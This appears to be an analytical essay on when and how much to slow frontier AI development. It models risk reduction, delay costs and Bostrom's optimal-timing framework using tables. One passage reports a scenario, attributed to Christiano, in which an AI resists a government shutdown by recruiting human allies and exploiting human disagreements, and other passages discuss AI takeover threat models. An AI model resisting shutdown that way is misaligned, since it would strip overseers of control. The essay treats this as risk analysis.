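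Theft is one way a late stop could fail. Christiano doesn't think the leading companies' security is strong enough, so if one of them built a very powerful model and held it back for safety, someone might well steal the model or the methods behind it. He thinks the companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi writes that a company that paused because its model was dangerous would suddenly be in a close race with a thief even less able to proceed safely, and so could no longer safely stay paused.

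People may also notice too late that development is going wrong. Christiano thinks current risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect this. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about waiting for the Automated Coder milestone, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones too, or the government may have changed its mind about acting.

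The AI itself could also resist a government shutdown. In Gibbs's report, Christiano describes a system that does this by recruiting human allies and exploiting disagreements between people. Ordinary people might be unable to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or a government or technology company was abusing AI. This scenario requires a system that is both able and inclined to run such a campaign, and people disagree about whether AI systems would be.

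In the example of the two holds, with the table's first set of inputs, the late hold is worth less than the early one if its chance of happening is below about one in five (2,250 ÷ 12,000 = 19%). Christiano also expects a slowdown now to make a later one more likely. If the early hold raised the chance of a late one by 20 percentage points, that increase alone would be worth 2,400 researcher-months, slightly more than the 2,250 from research done during the early hold.

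The AI Futures Project argues that pacing sooner also sets a precedent and teaches governments how to do it competently. It recommends trying out a safety quota of 5 to 20% of compute now, partly to find out how much of the research companies should have to publish. Carlsmith gives another reason to start early, which has little to do with alignment. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build and defences don't keep up, the world becomes more dangerous as models improve, so a pause of a given length is safer if it happens earlier.

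Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, also reaches this conclusion about timing. According to Tom Reed, Irving's careful answer to the question of when governments should slow the race to superintelligence is some time in the past, and his useful answer is now.

An early slowdown uses up part of the lead over unrestricted rivals. The AI Futures Project also notes that it mostly lengthens the time before the Automated Coder and lengthens the later takeoff by less. In August, its members agreed that companies should slow down sharply from about the Automated Coder onwards, but disagreed about whether to do so immediately. Some thought an immediate slowdown would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly good. All of them supported a moderate trial.

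The disagreement shrinks as forecasts get shorter. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down. If he is right, brakes that take a year to build have about a one-in-three chance of being too late, and the supposedly early months are close to the dangerous ones. Someone who expects the Automated Coder in 2030 has more reason to save the lead for later, but could still build the brakes now.

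### Whether a slowdown also slows safety work

A common objection is that alignment research depends on the same models, chips and people as capabilities research, so a rule that slows one will slow the other. This is partly true, and what matters is which of them slows down more. If a rule makes capabilities progress *N* times slower and alignment research *M* times slower, the amount of alignment research completed before the next milestone changes by a factor of:

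*N* ÷ *M*

The table applies this to two kinds of rule, using the AI Futures Model's sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut in compute and the earlier example of a new model that makes research 25% faster.

| Rule | Capabilities progress | Alignment research | Alignment research before the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cut that exempts alignment | 6 times slower | Unchanged | 6 times as much |
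| Compute cut that also halves the speed of alignment research | 6 times slower | 2 times slower | 3 times as much |
| Waiting period that exempts alignment, while it lasts | 1.25 times slower | Unchanged | 1.25 times as much |
| Waiting period without an exemption, while it lasts | 1.25 times slower | 1.25 times slower | Unchanged |

The waiting period in the last row produces a real delay but no extra alignment research of the kind that AI speeds up. It still helps with sequential work that doesn't depend on the newest model, such as a long experiment or a theoretical project. Much of a waiting period's value therefore depends on whether it exempts alignment research, as Anthropic's 14-day trial does.

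Exemptions are hard to enforce because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and the companies know far more about it than any regulator. Some exempt work will therefore bring the next milestone closer, as the AI Futures Project assumed when it modelled its quotas.

Some people who want a slowdown don't want more alignment research. Stephen Casper told Liron Shapira in an interview that he supports a pause but would also campaign against current alignment research. Carlsmith disagrees with people who would give up technical safety work and campaign only for an international ban. He thinks governments could probably maintain a pause based on limiting compute for at least a few years, but doubts it would last for decades because it is hard to verify that nobody is secretly improving algorithms. If a pause can last only a few years, researchers have to make the necessary alignment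 progress in that time.

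## From extra months to lower risk

Extra alignment research should make a catastrophe less likely, but saying how much less likely takes another assumption. The simplest is that each year of preparation removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at *R*₀ and each year removes a share *s*, the risk after *t* years is:

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *s*)^*t*

The table starts from a risk of 50%.

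| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk after 4 months | Risk after 1 year | Risk after 2 years | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 45% | 40.5% | 37 years |
| 30% | 44% | 35% | 24.5% | 11 years |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 12.5% | under 6 years |

A four-month delay lowers the risk by less than 2 percentage points in the first row and about 10 in the last. Raising the assumed share from 30% to 50% lowers the risk about as much as doubling the delay to eight months would. Nobody has measured this share, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because with no AI takeovers so far there is no failure rate to track.

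The gain also depends on the starting risk. If that is only 5%, four months of preparation that cuts risk by 30% a year lowers it by about half a percentage point. Two people who agree on how well preparation works can value the same delay very differently if they disagree about the starting risk.

### Where the risk figures come from

The AI Futures Project estimates, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that its example risk limits would lower this to around 40%.

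The limit of 1% a month for each of three companies adds up to a total risk of 40% only if takeoff lasts about 17 months. That is slightly shorter than the 18 months at full speed, although risk limits should make takeoff longer. Over 30 months, the same limit would add up to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company would have to stay just under 0.6% a month. The full-speed case works out at about 2.5% a month.

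If an extra year alone caused the fall from 75% to 40%, it would have removed 47% of the risk. That probably overstates the effect of delay, because risk limits also push companies towards safer designs and closer monitoring. In Gan's model of racing companies, a 15-month delay also lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, which removes about 40% of the risk per year. But that figure follows from his assumptions, so it is not independent evidence.

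It is also unclear what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project mentions an early test (the US government can no longer shut down the AI companies) and a late one (more than a billion people are dead). A forecaster who uses the early test should usually give a higher probability of takeover.

In his Hinton Lectures, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also said that any such estimate is subjective, because there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past events to draw on. His estimate assumes development that is both fast and careless, and he didn't say how much slowing down alone would reduce the risk.

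### A year or two, or many years

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks many years are needed. They differ on several premises.

They have different targets. Lifland asks what would make the risk "very small", a phrase he quotes from Amodei's second essay. If preparation halves the risk each year, two years cut it from 50% to 12.5%. Most people would call that a great reduction, but few would call a 12.5% risk very small.

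They also differ on how fast safety research can go. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. To cut the risk from 50% to 1% in two years, preparation would have to remove 86% of the remaining risk each year.

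The third difference is over how much time one country can gain alone. Lifland interprets Amodei as thinking a domestic slowdown is probably enough, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. If the American lead allows only about a year, the risk would have to fall by 98% in that year to reach 1%.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and partly because AI has great benefits. Lifland would pause and test whether China is willing to negotiate.

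Lifland seems right that a year or two is very unlikely to make a 50% risk very small. Amodei's claim about greatly reducing the risk requires a much smaller reduction, since removing 30% of the remaining risk each year would halve it in two years.

### The best time to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the safety gained by waiting against the downsides, considering only the interests of people now alive. In his basic model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence, which means a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A failed launch of superintelligence kills everyone. After a successful one, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years.

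If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

If people can wait, the risk falls by a fixed share each year, as in the simple formula. The best launch date follows in three steps:

1. Let *P* be the current risk of a failed launch and λ = −ln(1 − *s*) the continuous rate at which it falls. Waiting lowers the risk by λ*P* a year.
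2. Waiting also costs lives. People die at a rate *m*₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Only a share 1 − *P* of those who die waiting would have survived the launch, so the yearly cost is *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.
3. People should launch when the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + λ).

If safety progress cuts the risk by 10%, 30% or 50% a year, the formula gives launch risks of about 19%, 6% and 3%. Starting from a 50% risk, people would wait 9.4, 5.8 and 3.9 years to reach those levels.

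Bostrom then also assumes that people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, that life after the launch is twice as good, and that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. The table gives the best wait under these assumptions, with the remaining risk at launch in brackets.

| Safety progress a year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
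| 1% | none (5%) | 4 days (20%) | 4.4 years (48%) | 32 years (58%) |
| 10% | none (5%) | 1.1 years (18%) | 8.4 years (21%) | 12.5 years (21%) |
| 50% | 4 months (4%) | 2.3 years (4%) | 3.6 years (4%) | 4.2 years (4%) |
| 90% | 7 months (1%) | 1.2 years (1%) | 1.6 years (1%) | 1.8 years (1%) |

The best wait is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low, and often shorter when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom emphasises that most of the best waits are modest. Even so, someone who accepts Christiano's 50% risk estimate and safety progress of 10 to 90% a year should want a delay of 1.6 to 8.4 years, far longer than a waiting period would provide.

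The timing of the delay also matters. In a later version of the model, safety work speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. It removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that. If that system is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best pause begins when the system exists and lasts 1.3 years. If people could also choose how fast to build the system, they would build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

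Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument against slowing down early depends on developers being able to stop at the right moment, which Christiano doubts. Bostrom also assumes the rates of safety progress.

Another version adds safety tests, so people can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In the five-year example, where the risk is unknown at first, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause.

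### Whose lives count

These results depend heavily on counting only people alive now. They would each lose about 40 years of life in a failed launch, which is little compared with a possible 1,400. Someone who also cares about future generations would count all the lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom notes that on this view, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

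For example, suppose people care only about humanity's long-term survival, and dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. They should delay launch for as long as safety progress lowers the overall chance of extinction. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, they would launch after about 38 years, at a risk just under 1%. The basic model gives 9.4 years and a risk of 19%.

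Some commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its starting point. One argued that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another said that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. A third defended the approach, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves and their living family and friends.

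Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this is the correct moral view overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The first critic expected people to quote it to argue for acceleration anyway.

Most published risk figures also don't match the risk in Bostrom's model, which is the chance that everyone dies or, more generally, the share of people who die. Christiano's 50% estimate is for AI taking control, which he thinks would probably kill many people but might not kill everyone. Using it in the model would overstate the danger to people now alive if many of them survived a takeover.

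### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 20 million would die during a four-month delay. Superintelligence would prevent only some of those deaths, since new treatments would take time to reach people.

At a starting risk of 50%, the average person loses about 0.4 percentage points of the chance to live in Bostrom's better future by waiting four months, while the simple formula gives a safety gain of 2 to 10 points. At a starting risk of 5%, the loss rises to about 0.8 points. If preparation removes 30% of the risk each year, the gain is only about 0.6 points.

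Delay does more harm to people who are old or ill. With safety progress of 30% a year, Bostrom's basic formula implies that an immediate launch is best for the average person at any risk below about 6%. For someone with ten years left to live, the limit is about 22%. Bostrom adds that people with a poor quality of life have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

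The world may also be more dangerous during a pause. Existing AI could help people make biological weapons or destabilise politics, and more advanced AI might have helped to counter this. Bostrom tested a doubling of the death rate during the pause. In his scenario where the system already exists and the starting risk is 20%, this shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about 7 months.

Governments could misuse the powers they need to enforce a delay. Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement apparatus could push a country towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup.

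A temporary pause could also become permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and a single international body would face no competitor pressing it to decide. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters.

The size of these risks depends on the measure. A leading company can pause without a new regulator, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. Under a worldwide ban, development could not continue elsewhere, so a mistake could last much longer.

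Such side effects could outweigh a small gain in safety. If preparation removes only 10% of the risk each year, four extra months lower a 50% risk by 1.7 percentage points. A measure that raised the chance of some equally bad outcome, such as a permanent dictatorship, by 2 percentage points would then do more harm than good.

### When a few months decide everything or nothing

Some kinds of preparation help only once they are complete. Suppose researchers are developing a method that would remove the whole 50% risk if developers had it in time. A four-month delay would remove the entire risk if the method would be ready three months after the dangerous model, but none of it if the method would take five months.

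Nobody knows the gap in advance, so the value of the delay is an average over the possible gaps. If the method is equally likely to be ready at any time in the ten years after the model, the delay has a one-in-thirty chance of being long enough, which lowers the expected risk by 1.7 points. The formula gives the same reduction when preparation removes 10% a year. If the method is equally likely to be ready at any time in the first year after the model, the chance is one in three and the expected risk falls by about 17 points.

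Measures that each cause too short a delay can still delay AI long enough together. If a safeguard needs five more months, two three-month delays would be enough, provided that they add up.

Slowing the leader has no further benefit once an unrestricted rival has caught up. The value of an extra month can also drop suddenly when the easy safety work runs out. In Bostrom's model with changing rates of progress, the best pause lengths cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, when safety progress slows down.

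### A waiting period from rule to risk

The table shows step by step how a 60-to-90-day waiting period for all American companies would affect the risk. It uses TED-AI as a proxy for the first dangerous capability and assumes a starting risk of 50%.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to TED-AI if the rule covers every improvement | 3.5 months | 4 months | 5 months | Modelled |
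| Share of the delay left after gaps in coverage, a late start and evasion | 25% | 60% | 100% | Guessed |
| Actual delay | 0.9 months | 2.4 months | 5 months | Calculated |
| Value of each month gained, compared with an ordinary month of safety work | Half | Equal | Double | Guessed |
| Ordinary months of safety work gained | 0.4 | 2.4 | 10 | Calculated |
| Share of the risk removed by an ordinary year of safety work | 10% | 30% | 50% | Guessed |
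| Remaining risk | 49.8% | 46.6% | 28% | Calculated |
| Reduction in risk | 0.2 points | 3.4 points | 22 points | Calculated |
| Cost of the delay to people now alive, in Bostrom's basic model | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | Calculated |

The first row uses Lifland's range, which is close to the 126 days that Gould and Bostock found for superintelligence with a 60-day wait. The second row's low figure is low because exempting small improvements could shorten the wait, and because Congress might act only in the summer. The value of each month depends on whether alignment research is exempt from the wait, and on how much capable AI helps with that research.

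Even the longest delay in the table would probably leave American companies ahead of Chinese ones, so the chain has no separate step for Chinese companies catching up. But a shorter lead could make American companies less careful, and the table doesn't include that effect.

The reduction in risk ranges from 0.2 to 22 percentage points, but either end would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 0.7 to 10 points is more reasonable. The reduction also scales with the starting risk, with a middle estimate of 0.7 points if the risk starts at 10% and 5.2 points if it starts at 75%.

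Better forecasts of the delay would hardly narrow this range. Even if the full rule were certain to delay TED-AI by exactly four months, the reduction in risk could be anywhere from 0.2 to 18.5 points. If instead an ordinary year of safety work were certain to remove 30% of the risk, the range would be 0.6 to 13 points.
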